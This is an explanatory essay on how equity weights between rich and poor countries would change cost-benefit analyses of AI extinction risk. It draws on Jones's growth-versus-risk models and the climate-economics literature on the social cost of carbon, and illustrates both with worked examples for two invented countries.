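# Equity weighting between rich and poor countries in cost-benefit analysis of AI catastrophe

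## The trade-off between AI growth and catastrophe, and the countries it averages together

Economists have begun to ask how much risk of an AI catastrophe would be worth accepting in exchange for faster growth. They use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a decision's total benefits with its total costs. Equity weighting, best known from the economics of climate change, adjusts those totals by giving a dollar more weight when the person who gains or loses it is poor. This can change the answer when the people who bear the costs and the people who benefit have different incomes.

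AI may well be such a case. A catastrophe that killed everyone would include countries that had neither built the technology nor earned anything from it, while the gains could go mostly to the countries that built it. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) predicts that, without new forms of taxation, AI will probably widen the divide between rich and poor countries, because a handful of wealthy nations control the advanced chips and host most of the companies that build frontier models, while other countries have to rent access. That prediction could be wrong, but the main economic models of AI's growth and danger can't represent such a divide in any case, since they describe a single person, usually with an American income.

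### Gains and deaths in dollars

Much cost-benefit analysis relies on the Kaldor–Hicks test, which a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Suppose an AI system would add $10 trillion to incomes in rich countries and expose people in poor countries to a danger they would pay $2 trillion to avoid. Allowing the system would pass the test, because the winners could pay the losers $2 trillion and still be $8 trillion ahead, even if they actually paid nothing. The usual defence of the test is that governments can share out the gains through taxes and benefits, so analysts need only look at the total. This works tolerably within one country but much less well across borders, where no single government taxes the winners and pays the losers.

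Economists include the risk of death in cost-benefit analysis by using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the VSL is $10 million. US policymakers use roughly that figure. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist whose work dominates this small literature, applies the VSL to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

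This arithmetic gets strange as the risk grows. For a 30% risk it gives $3 million, which hardly anyone could pay. It also says nothing about the other side of the ledger, where somebody has to decide how much a person who is already comfortable gains by becoming ten times richer. Both problems call for a utility function, a formula that turns consumption into well-being. Jones uses a standard one from macroeconomics:

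u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here c is a person's annual consumption, and γ is the curvature, which sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. Climate economists usually write γ as η. The value of that extra dollar, called marginal utility, equals c^(−γ). When a person's consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much to them if γ = 1, a quarter as much if γ = 2, and an eighth as much if γ = 3. The utility formula would divide by zero at γ = 1, so ū + log c, called log utility, replaces it in that case.

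Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative, so without the positive constant ū every life would have a lower utility than being dead. As consumption grows, the negative term shrinks towards zero and utility rises towards ū but never exceeds it. Economists call this bounded utility.

The ceiling is low. We measure consumption in units of the average American's present consumption, so that person has c = 1. With γ = 2, Jones's calibration, which comes next, puts ū at 7 and the average American's utility today at 6. Infinite wealth could therefore add only one unit, or half a unit if γ = 3. If γ is 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and enough wealth can outweigh almost anything.

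### Jones's stopping rule

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with an AI that society can run for as long as it likes. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g per year, and each year there is a probability δ that everyone dies. Once society switches it off, people, if they have survived, keep the standard of living they have reached. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, so society chooses only how many years' worth to take.

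Consider one more year. The cost is δ times u(c), because death takes away everything that life is worth. The benefit is the extra consumption, g times c, multiplied by marginal utility u′(c). Dividing both by c·u′(c) gives the rule. Continue while

δ·v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c)

The value of survival, u(c)/u′(c), is the utility of a year of life divided by the marginal utility of consumption, which converts it to dollars. Dividing again by c gives v, the value of that year as a multiple of annual consumption. Jones calculates v from the value of a statistical life (VSL). A VSL of $10 million, spread over the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left, is $250,000 a year. Annual consumption per person in the United States is about $40,000, so v is about 6, meaning that a year of an American's life is worth about six years of American consumption.

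Now put in numbers. If AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, the cost at the start is 1% times 6, or 6%, and the benefit is 10%. Society should go ahead. But v rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and less use for the next dollar, and the time to stop comes when v reaches 10. For the utility function above,

v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

and the answer depends enormously on γ. With log utility, v climbs so slowly that consumption has to rise 55-fold before it reaches 10. That takes 40 years of AI growth and means accepting a 33% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%, after four and a half years and a 4% chance of extinction. With γ = 3 it takes 2.4 years and a 2% chance.

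Doubling the annual risk to 2% raises the initial cost to 12%, which is already above the benefit, so society should never switch the AI on for any of these values of γ. Jones openly says he made up both the 1% and the 2%, so the example is useful for showing how sharply the answer changes with the assumed risk, but not for setting policy.

### The one-time gamble

Jones's second model gets rid of the invented annual risk by asking a different question. Society adopts the AI once and for all. With probability δ everyone dies immediately; otherwise growth is faster for ever. A planner adds up everyone's utility over time, discounting the future, and adopts the AI if expected welfare is higher with it than without. The highest probability of catastrophe at which the planner would still say yes is the acceptable risk:

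δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100. The discount rate net of births is 1%. A worked case shows how little the growth buys. At γ = 2, with starting population and consumption both set to 1, total discounted utility comes to 325 without AI and 341.7 with AI growth of 10% a year. The ratio is 0.951, so the acceptable risk is 4.9%. Jones's results for four versions of the good outcome are these:

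| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the fourth column, infinite consumption for everybody, starting tomorrow, justifies a risk of only 7.1% at γ = 2, because utility has a ceiling. An American's utility would rise from 6 to the ceiling of 7. If living standards otherwise stayed the same, that gain would be worth a one-in-seven chance of death, or about 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would close half of the gap anyway, in discounted terms, so the justified risk is only one in fourteen.

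The ceiling does not apply to gains in life expectancy. An AI that halves mortality doubles life expectancy to 200 years, and those extra years are in the same units as the years that extinction would destroy, so at γ = 2 the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. The size of this effect depends far more on an assumption about medicine than on anything in economics. It also depends on the discount rate. When Jones lowers the net discount rate from 1% to −0.45%, which gives future generations more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without the medical gains and rises from 30.4% to 91.2% with them.

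Jones also points out that his planner treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in either case. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed with them would accept less risk.

All these figures come from the November 2023 working paper, and its formulas reproduce them. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), with a somewhat different model. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) summarises a revised draft in which the planner may discount future generations at a different rate from the one individuals apply to their own futures.

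In his August 2025 slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones summarizes the published findings as an acceptable risk of 33% with log utility, 2% or less with γ at 2 or 3, and 25% at γ = 3 if AI halves mortality. The working paper shows the same pattern but gives 4.9% for γ = 2, well above the 2% in the slides. In a May 2024 interview with Jones, SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, the acceptable risk still rises from 4% to 25% or more when mortality halves. The 4.9% therefore follows correctly from the 2023 formulas, but perhaps Jones would no longer quote it.

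### One person stands for everyone

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* by comparing scenarios in which AI takes over most decisions from humans. These range from a fully automated economy in which a benevolent AI maximises human welfare to immediate or delayed human extinction. They find that an "optimizing representative individual" would devote substantial resources to reducing the danger and would in some cases prefer that nobody develop such an AI. Only unbounded utility overturns this result, as in Jones's model, and even then the planner would spend a great deal on safety.

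The analysis relies heavily on a "representative individual", a standard device in macroeconomics in which one imaginary person with average consumption stands in for the population and the planner maximises that person's welfare. Jones does the same thing with N identical people. Each of them enjoys the faster growth and dies if the gamble fails, so N appears on both sides of his rule and cancels.

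An equity weight would cancel for the same reason. Suppose the planner multiplies every dollar by a weight w that depends on the income of the person who gains or loses it. Everyone in the model has the same income, so everyone has the same w, and the rule becomes

δ·w·N·v(c) ≤ w·N·g

The weight w drops out along with N, so a planner would accept the same risk however much they cared about inequality. Jones set out to study the trade-off between growth and extinction, and one income is enough for that. He does note in passing that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to gamble. But his planner never has to add a poor person's gamble to a rich person's, and a weight could make a difference only when the two are added.

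Two extensions of Jones's model change other assumptions but still give everyone the same income. Houlden lets the economy grow by 2% a year even after society switches the AI off, which in one case shortens the best time to run it from 37 years to 15. He also considers pauses for safety research. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post, lets AI change population growth. The acceptable risk ranges from 52% down to 8%, depending on how averse the planner is to gambles over the number of people alive.

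*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* starts instead from the remaining life expectancy of people alive today. If that is 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of annihilation is below 97%. This threshold is calculated from years of life, not dollars, so income doesn't affect it. The working paper also reports that prioritarian weighting, a relative of equity weighting that gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, shortens the best timelines further.

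The model of stock prices in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) comes closest to representing an unequal world. It has two groups, a typical household and the owners of private AI companies. In each period there is some chance of a sudden leap in AI, which either kills everyone or raises total consumption while cutting the household's share of it. In the baseline, a survivable leap raises total consumption by 50% and halves the household's share, so the household consumes 25% less than before.

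A risk-averse household in that position may rationally want to block AI development that would benefit society as a whole, because it cannot insure itself by buying a stake in the private companies. The worry about poor countries is similar, but Chen's two groups live in the same economy, and Chen puts no equity weights on their gains and losses.

Chen writes in the preface that AI agents generated the rest of the paper, and that the proposition about blocking AI is incorrect as written because it holds only without the risk of extinction. So the one formal result that links an unequal share of the gains to a wish to stop AI fails when extinction is possible, which is the case that matters for catastrophe.

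As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a model of the choice between AI growth and extinction that includes countries with different incomes, let alone one that fully applies equity weights. The literature is young and scattered, so such a model may exist in a working paper that few people have noticed. The parts needed to build one already exist. Jones models the choice between growth and extinction risk, and climate economists have debated for decades how to weigh a dollar in a rich country against a dollar in a poor one.

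### Rich and Poor

An example with two invented countries connects those pieces. Rich has 1 billion people, who consume $40,000 each per year. Poor has 4 billion, who consume $8,000 each. With US consumption set to 1, as in Jones's calibration, a person in Rich has c = 1 and a person in Poor has c = 0.2. Poor has 80% of the people and 44% of the consumption, $32 trillion out of $72 trillion a year.

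Unless otherwise stated, everyone in both countries has the same utility function, with ū at the level Jones derives from American data, and his assumptions about growth, mortality and discounting apply to both countries. The same catastrophe kills everyone in both. The example varies who receives the gains. The results come from applying the 2023 formulas. They illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates for real countries.

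The acceptable risk depends heavily on the choice of representative person. Jones uses an American, who at γ = 2 would accept a 4.9% risk for growth of 10% a year. Average consumption across Rich and Poor together is $14,400, or 0.36 of the American level. Using that figure in the same formula, with everything else unchanged, raises the acceptable risk to 14.2%.

Both calculations use the same technology, danger and γ, but changing the imaginary person's income almost triples the acceptable risk. It is also not obvious that $14,400 is the right income to use, since nobody in either country lives on it.

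## What an equity weight is and how climate economics has used it

A planner responsible for Rich and Poor can work out what happens to the people of each country separately and then add up the results, instead of inventing a person who lives on $14,400. A dollar then no longer has one fixed value, because an extra dollar benefits someone living on $8,000 more than someone living on $40,000. An equity weight is a number that expresses this difference.

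### Deriving the weight

Suppose the planner measures welfare as the plain sum of everybody's utility,

W = u(c₁) + u(c₂) + … + u(c_N)

using the utility function from Jones's model. A policy changes one person's annual consumption c by a small amount, Δ dollars. That person's utility changes by Δ times their marginal utility, or Δ·c^(−γ), and the planner's total changes by the same amount. The constant ū plays no part, since it is the same before and after. It matters only when somebody dies.

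The planner now has an answer in units of utility, which are no use for comparison with a budget. To get back to dollars, they choose a reference person and divide by that person's marginal utility. This gives the number of dollars that would do the reference person as much good, or as much harm, as Δ dollars do to the person affected. The factor that multiplies Δ is the equity weight:

w = (reference income / own income)^γ

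The weight equals one at the reference income, which in this example is Rich's $40,000. (The example uses consumption, which climate economists treat as more or less interchangeable with income here.) A person in Poor has a fifth of the reference income, so a dollar in Poor counts as $5 if γ = 1 and as $25 if γ = 2. In 2023, US officials proposed γ = 1.4, which gives someone on half the reference income a weight of 2.6.

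This planner counts everyone's utility equally and has no separate dislike of inequality. The poor get a higher weight only because marginal utility falls as people get richer. As Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026) point out in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, some economists therefore prefer the name "welfare weights". Others keep "equity weights" for any extra priority that a planner might give to disadvantaged people. Most of the climate literature ignores the distinction.

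The economist Arthur Okun had a good way of making such numbers concrete. Imagine carrying money from a rich person to a poor one in a leaky bucket, and ask how much could leak out before the trip stopped being worth making. For a small transfer from Rich to Poor, the answers are:

| Curvature γ | Weight on a dollar in Poor | Largest tolerable leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 3.1 | 68% |
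| 1 | 5 | 80% |
| 1.4 | 9.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 25 | 96% |
| 3 | 125 | 99% |

People who find γ = 2 natural for their own savings may be surprised that it also justifies taking a dollar from one person to help another with a fifth of their consumption, even if up to 96 cents is lost along the way.

The weights can reverse a decision. The AI system described earlier passes the Kaldor–Hicks test because its $10 trillion gain in rich countries exceeds a $2 trillion danger to poor ones. If the two groups are Rich and Poor and γ = 1, the danger counts as $10 trillion and the system only breaks even. At γ = 2, the danger counts as $50 trillion, so the system fails.

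But the weight is accurate only for small changes. Ten trillion dollars is $10,000 for each person in Rich, a 25% rise, and the last of those dollars is worth less than the first. If the planner adds up the utilities exactly at γ = 1, the gain is worth $8.9 trillion and the danger $10.3 trillion, so the system fails the cost-benefit test. The error grows quickly with the size of the change. At γ = 2, a weight of 25 overstates the benefit by a factor of two if consumption in Poor doubles, and understates the loss by the same factor if consumption halves.

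This limitation mostly doesn't matter in climate economics, where the aim is usually to estimate the damage from a single tonne of carbon dioxide. But Zito Guerriero and colleagues warn that multiplying that estimate by a large quantity of emissions understates the total damage. A model in which consumption may rise many times over, or everybody may die, should sum utilities directly and use the weight to help interpret the result.

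### The first climate estimates

Equity weighting took hold in climate economics through the social cost of carbon, the estimated dollar damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. By this reasoning, it is worth a government's while to avoid a tonne whenever doing so costs less than the damage it would cause. The damage is spread over every country and several centuries, so whoever estimates it must decide how to add a loss in Mozambique to one in the United States.

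*Discounting and distributional considerations in the context of global warming* (Azar and Sterner 2017, a reprint of their 1996 article) was an early and influential use of equity weights. Azar and Sterner assumed that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost rich and poor countries alike 1.5% of income, used log utility (γ = 1), and counted future people's welfare as much as that of people alive today. They estimated the damage at $260 to $590 per ton of carbon, or roughly $70 to $160 per tonne of carbon dioxide. William Nordhaus's DICE model, the best-known model of the time, had given an estimate 50 to 100 times smaller. Azar and Sterner attribute nearly all of the gap to the discount rate, the weight on costs in the developing world and a better model of the carbon cycle together.

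Under their assumptions, a loss of 1.5% costs each person in Rich $600 and each person in Poor $120. With γ = 1, the weight of 5 turns Poor's $120 into $600, so everyone's loss counts the same. Weighting raises the two countries' combined loss from $1.08 trillion to $3 trillion, 2.8 times as much, and Poor's share of it from 44% to 80%.

*The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages* (Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce, 1997) followed a public dispute over the second report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In that report, the same reduction in the risk of death had a lower dollar value in poor countries because people there can pay less for it, and critics called this unethical. Fankhauser and colleagues used welfare theory to address the problem, and proposed converting utility back to dollars with the marginal utility of a person on the world's average consumption. This rescales every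 weight so that people in rich countries get weights below one, but the ratio between a rich person's weight and a poor person's stays the same.

### An eightfold increase

The most thorough recent calculation followed a change in US government guidance. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulation, revised Circular A-4, its instructions to agencies on cost-benefit analysis. The revision allowed agencies to multiply costs and benefits by equity weights, defined relative to the US median income. After reviewing the evidence, officials proposed γ = 1.4 as a reasonable estimate. The weights were optional, but an agency that used them had to apply them to every cost and benefit. It could present the weighted result as its main analysis or as a check on an unweighted one.

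Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024), in *Equity Weighting Increases the Social Cost of Carbon*, examined how equity weighting would affect climate policy. They used GIVE, one of three models behind the social cost of carbon of $190 per tonne that the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted in December 2023. They gave each country a weight based on its income relative to US income, so a country with a third of US income got a weight of nearly 5.

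The social cost of carbon rose by a factor of nearly eight. The factor ranges from about 4 to about 10 for values of γ between 1 and 1.5, and is more than 25 at γ = 2. By comparison, an increase of just over threefold came mainly from the lower discount rate, which economists and officials had argued about for years.

With γ = 1.4, the weighted figure ranges from $400 to over $1,300 per tonne, depending on how much the planner discounts future people's welfare simply because it lies in the future. The ratio of weighted to unweighted damage hardly depends on this discounting, so the factor of eight is more robust than any of the dollar figures.

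The increase is so large because carbon dioxide harms the whole world, and the American median is above the 90th percentile of world income, so more than nine in ten people get a weight above one. When a US regulation affects only Americans, half of them earn more than the median and half earn less, so weights above and below one tend to offset each other. The cost of a US climate rule also falls on Americans, whose weights are around one, so weighting raises the estimated harm from emissions much more than the cost of cutting them. There is no reason to expect the same imbalance with AI, where poor people could have a large stake in the benefits as well as the danger.

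The calculation also depends on whether a government counts foreigners at all. Prest and colleagues distinguish between giving people abroad no weight, counting their dollars like American dollars, and weighting their dollars by income. Moving from the first option to the second can change the social cost of carbon tenfold, and moving from the second to the third has about as large an effect. A finance ministry still has to decide whether to count foreigners, because only a global planner counts them by definition.

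GIVE treats everyone in a country as having the same income. Prest and colleagues expect that accounting for inequality within countries would raise the result further. This is likely at γ = 1.4 but not at every value. If damage takes the same percentage from everybody, each person's loss of utility is proportional to c^(1−γ). At γ = 1 that loss is the same for everyone, so using average incomes instead of individual ones makes no difference. At γ = 2 the poor lose much more utility than the rich, so a model that put all five billion people in Rich and Poor on $14,400 would understate the weighted loss by about a third. Below γ = 1 averages slightly overstate the loss.

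### One parameter with three jobs

In the standard model γ controls more than the weight between rich and poor countries. It also sets how much people dislike risk, because someone whose marginal utility falls quickly loses more from a bad outcome than they gain from an equally large good one. And it controls how much less a dollar is worth to future generations, who will probably be richer. The usual formula for the discount rate, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, is

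discount rate = pure rate of time preference + γ × growth rate

The pure rate discounts future welfare just because it comes later. With a pure rate of 0.1% and growth of 2%, the discount rate is 2.1% at γ = 1 and 4.1% at γ = 2.

The pure rate can reflect the risk of extinction instead of impatience. As Zito Guerriero and colleagues explain, Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the British government set it at 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that humanity dies out for a reason other than climate change, in which case no climate damage would follow. That rate implies a 9.5% risk of extinction over a century. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six would give a rate of about 0.18%. Stern's review therefore included a probability of extinction, but only as a reason to give slightly less weight to the distant future.

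A higher γ has two opposing effects on the social cost of carbon. It gives less weight to damage to the rich people of the future and more weight to damage to the poor. Suppose a tonne emitted today will do $200 of damage in Rich and $100 in Poor in fifty years' time. Both countries grow by 2% a year until then, the pure rate is zero, and the reference is still a person in Rich today. People in Rich will then consume about $108,000 a year and people in Poor about $21,500, still well below the reference. At γ = 0 the total damage is $300. At γ = 0.5 it falls to $258, because the discount on Rich's damage outweighs the extra weight on Poor's. The total is $260 at γ = 1, $298 at γ = 1.5 and $373 at γ = 2.

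Prest and colleagues find the same U-shaped curve in GIVE. They and other economists describe it as an old result, but it makes arguments about equity confusing, because someone who raises γ from 0 to 0.5 out of concern for the poor may get a lower estimate of the damage from carbon. Prest and colleagues isolate the effect of the weights by comparing two calculations that use the same γ for risk and time, one with equity weights and the other with every weight set to one. This comparison produces the factor of eight.

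Anyone who puts equity weights into Jones's model needs the same precaution. With identical people and no equity weights, raising γ from about 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk from 35% to 4.9%. Over the same range, the weight on a dollar in Poor rises from 5 to 25. Analysts therefore have to compare a weighted answer at γ = 2 with an unweighted answer at γ = 2, or they will mistake the effect of a ceiling on utility for an effect of concern about inequality.

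Growth can change the weights too. If Poor catches up with Rich, a dollar of future damage there will deserve less extra weight than a dollar of damage today. Van der Ploeg, Groom and Emmerling (2023), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Intragenerational Inequality and Economic Uncertainty*, derive a formula that adjusts the discount rate for risk and for inequality within and between generations. In their formula, growth that reduces inequality within a generation lowers the social cost of carbon.

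### Separate values for time and inequality

*Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Anthoff and Emmerling, 2019) uses separate parameters for aversion to inequality over time and between regions.

For each year, their planner first finds the equally distributed equivalent, the level of consumption that would be as good as the actual unequal distribution if everyone had it. The more the planner dislikes inequality between regions, the lower this level is. For Rich and Poor, average consumption is $14,400, but the equivalent is about $11,800 if inequality aversion is 0.7 and $9,500 if it is 2. The planner then adds up the yearly figures, using the other parameter to set how much less a dollar is worth in richer years. If the two parameters are equal, the result is the standard equity-weighted one. If inequality aversion is zero, only average consumption matters and the equity weights disappear.

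In the working-paper version, Anthoff and Emmerling (2016) set the value for time at 1.5 and the value for inequality between regions at 0.7, and ran two climate models with the United States as the reference. The social cost of carbon rose from about $16 to $41 per tonne in RICE and from $3 to about $8 in FUND. When they also allowed for inequality among the countries within each region, the figures fell slightly, to $39.50 and $7, as expected with an inequality value below 1. The U-shape also disappears, because with the value for time held fixed, more aversion to inequality always raises the social cost of carbon from an American point of view.

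The published article puts the central effect at an increase of two to three times. The models differ from GIVE, but much of the gap between this increase and a factor of eight must come from using 0.7 instead of 1.4. In the two-country example, a loss of 1.5% of income for everyone counts 1.9 times as much with weights at 0.7 and 4.8 times as much with weights at 1.4.

Is 0.7 a reasonable value, and should it differ from the others? One argument for a single value is impartiality. A poor person alive today, a poor person in the next century and a person who turns out poor because of bad luck all have the same need for an extra dollar, so treating them differently seems arbitrary. Consistency is a stronger argument. Most estimates of the social cost of carbon discount future damage because future people will be richer, as Zito Guerriero and colleagues show, and then add up today's losses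 across countries dollar for dollar. Diminishing marginal utility lowers the estimate in the first step and would raise it in the second, so economists who rely on it only in the first should explain why.

One argument against using a single parameter for all three jobs is that they involve different kinds of judgement. Risk aversion is a preference people have about their own lives, and researchers can in principle measure it. Aversion to inequality is a view about how consumption should be shared among people. Anthoff and Emmerling, who leave risk aside, see no theoretical reason why aversion to inequality should have the same value over time as between regions. They argue that a single parameter forces a bad compromise, because a value high enough to match how people save implies far more concern for poor countries than rich countries show.

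Estimates of inequality aversion vary with the kind of decision they are based on. *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy* (Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek, 2024) collects 435 estimates from 24 studies. Estimates from national tax systems and choices about income distribution are usually above 1, and mostly between 1 and 2, while those from foreign aid or transfers between identified people are usually below 1.

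The foreign-aid estimates use Okun's bucket in reverse. A donor who keeps giving when most of the money goes missing must put a high value on what arrives. Del Campo and colleagues found reports that 94% of American education aid to Zambia failed to reach its destination, which implies a value of 0.65. The average loss across the projects they examined was 79%. The inference works only if donors knew about the losses and gave to reduce inequality, and both assumptions are doubtful.

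A deeper problem with inferring ethical views from government budgets is that existing policies may be bad, as Del Campo and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that people are more generous when a tax system spreads the cost across a whole population than when they can see who pays, and that altruism towards foreigners may be weaker than loyalty to one's own society. Both plausibly explain why rich countries give little, but neither gives a global planner a reason to care less about Poor.

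A few studies derive the value from ethical principles instead. Under one principle, cutting a rich person's consumption by some percentage and raising a poor person's by the same percentage is an improvement, even though total consumption falls. This requires a value above 2 or, in a weaker version, at least 1. Most of the principles that Del Campo and colleagues review point to a value of 1 or more, and none sets an upper limit.

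Using a lower value for inequality than for time can also have the awkward implication that a unit of utility counts for less in Poor than in Rich. Suppose 1.5 describes how fast a person's marginal utility falls. A planner who added up utilities would then give a dollar in Poor a weight of 5^1.5, or 11.2. With a value of 0.7, the weight is 3.1, so the planner counts a unit of utility in Poor as 28% of a unit in Rich. Defenders of the lower value can reply that 1.5 describes how the planner treats time, not how anyone's utility behaves, but then they can no longer derive the weight from diminishing marginal utility. A range of 1 to 2, with 0.7 as a low case, seems the fairest reading of this literature.

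### Governments and researchers

On 31 January 2025, in Executive Order 14192, President Trump directed the Office of Management and Budget to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version. Under the 2003 version, agencies had often described the distribution of costs and benefits in words, if they covered it at all. The 2023 version allowed agencies to use equity weights for a little over a year, but did not establish a practice of using them. The US government had never used equity weights in a cost-benefit analysis as of August 2024, when Prest and colleagues published their results.

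Germany has gone furthest in adopting equity weights. As of 2024, its government used them in its official social cost of carbon, with German income as the reference, and they raised the figure by roughly as much as in the American calculation. Britain used an equity-weighted social cost of carbon in the early 2000s, with γ = 1, and as of 2024 its guidance still allowed equity weights in cost-benefit analysis generally. Prest and colleagues note that American regulators rely much more on cost-benefit analysis than other governments do, so adopting the weights would have affected policy more in the United States.

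Equity weights have also become less common in research. Using a database of 515 studies with original estimates of the social cost of carbon, Zito Guerriero and colleagues find that almost 40% of those published between 2000 and 2005 used equity weights in some form, compared with below 5% between 2020 and 2025. Most studies use average consumption, usually for the whole world, which has the same effect as setting γ to zero for differences between people alive at the same time. Jones's analysis of AI uses a single American, which has much the same effect.

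The common justification for adding up costs and benefits without equity weights is the Kaldor–Hicks test, which a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the test is either redundant or unacceptable. If the winners do compensate the losers, everyone ends up better off, and the test isn't needed to show that the policy is an improvement. If they don't, a policy can pass even though it makes some people worse off for the benefit of others, who may already be richer.

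## The choice of reference income

Every weight for Poor so far has been relative to Rich's $40,000. A planner could just as well take Poor's $8,000 as the reference income. At γ = 2, a dollar in Poor would then have a weight of 1 instead of 25, and a dollar in Rich a weight of 0.04 instead of 1. Both sets of weights reflect the same judgement, that a dollar in Poor counts 25 times as much as a dollar in Rich.

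A planner who worked in units of utility would need no reference income at all. With Δᵢ as each person's gain or loss in dollars, they would approve any policy for which

Σ cᵢ^(−γ)·Δᵢ > 0

Converting the total to dollars at a reference income r gives

Σ (r/cᵢ)^γ·Δᵢ > 0

The factor r^γ appears in every term, so a higher r increases every gain and loss by the same proportion. It cannot change whether a policy's benefits exceed its costs, or the ratio between them. Prest and colleagues compare choosing a reference income to choosing a unit. As with other units, mixing two in the same analysis causes errors.

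### A safety programme at three reference incomes

Suppose an AI system creates a 0.1% chance that everyone in Rich and Poor dies. In each later year there is a 0.1% chance that nobody is alive, so the expected loss is 0.1% of that year's well-being. For simplicity, consumption stays at its present level.

At γ = 2, a year of life has a utility of 6 in Rich and 2 in Poor. The two populations together have 14 billion units of utility a year, and the danger reduces this by 14 million. One unit is worth $40,000 to a person in Rich, about $5,200 to someone with the world mean income of $14,400, and $1,600 to a person in Poor. The loss is therefore worth $560 billion a year with Rich's income as the reference, about $73 billion with the world mean, and $22 billion with Poor's.

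Now suppose a safety programme would remove the danger entirely, at a cost to Rich of $100 billion a year, or $100 per person.

| Reference income | Weighted loss from the risk | Programme in plain dollars | Ratio | Programme, weighted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, $40,000 | $560 billion | $100 billion | 5.6 | $100 billion | 5.6 |
| World mean, $14,400 | $73 billion | $100 billion | 0.73 | $13 billion | 5.6 |
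| Poor, $8,000 | $22 billion | $100 billion | 0.22 | $4 billion | 5.6 |

The programme passes at all three reference incomes, with benefits 5.6 times its cost, if the analyst weights the cost as well as the loss. If the cost stays in plain dollars, the programme passes only when Rich's income is the reference, which gives a dollar from Rich a weight of one.

Leaving out the weights would have been safer. The people of Rich would pay $240 billion a year to eliminate the danger, and the people of Poor, whose survival has a much lower dollar value, would pay about $13 billion. The total of $253 billion also exceeds the cost. The programme therefore passes if both costs and benefits are weighted or if neither is. It fails only when an analyst weights one side, at the world mean or at Poor's income, and not the other.

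Each figure for the loss is the most that people on the reference income should pay, in total, to remove the danger. Rich should pay up to $560 billion a year, but Poor should pay no more than $22 billion a year if it had to fund the programme. An analyst who compares an unweighted cost with a weighted loss is therefore assuming, probably without noticing, that the people who pay have the reference income.

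### A hundredfold spread in the cost of carbon

The same effect explains some puzzling numbers in climate economics. *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change* (Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol, 2007) used the FUND climate model, which divides the world into 16 regions, and set γ at 1. It calculated the damage from a tonne of carbon in units of utility, then converted that figure to dollars separately for each region's average income and for the world average.

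In one scenario, with no discounting of future welfare for its own sake, the results are as follows:

| Reference income | Damage per tonne of carbon |
|---|---|
| Japan and South Korea | $354 |
| United States | $269 |
| Western Europe | $234 |
| World average | $50 |
| South Asia | $4.40 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $3.40 |

In the 2009 journal version, Anthoff and colleagues describe the spread as two orders of magnitude. All of it comes from the choice of reference region, not from disagreement about the climate or about how much inequality matters. At γ = 1, marginal utility is one divided by income, so each estimate is proportional to the income of the reference region. The highest estimate is about 100 times the lowest because the richest region had about 100 times the income of the poorest.

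The size of the gap also depends on how economists measure income. In a companion paper, Anthoff and Tol adjusted incomes for local prices instead of using market exchange rates, and the gap between the same two regions fell to a factor of 36. A higher γ would widen it again. At γ = 2, the factor would be 36 squared, or about 1,300.

Without weights, the damage in this scenario is $26 per tonne. Equity weighting therefore multiplies it by ten with an American reference income and cuts it by more than four-fifths with a South Asian one. A claim that equity weights change an estimate by some factor, such as the eightfold increase for the United States, means little until the reference income is clear.

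Unlike the reference income, the relative weights between regions can change the decision itself. In another scenario, in which Anthoff and colleagues discount future welfare by 3% a year, the unweighted estimate is a small benefit from emissions, $2.40 per tonne. With weights and an American reference, it becomes a damage of $2.50, because modest losses in sub-Saharan Africa now count for much more. Switching to an African reference would shrink the damage to a few cents but would not turn it back into a benefit.

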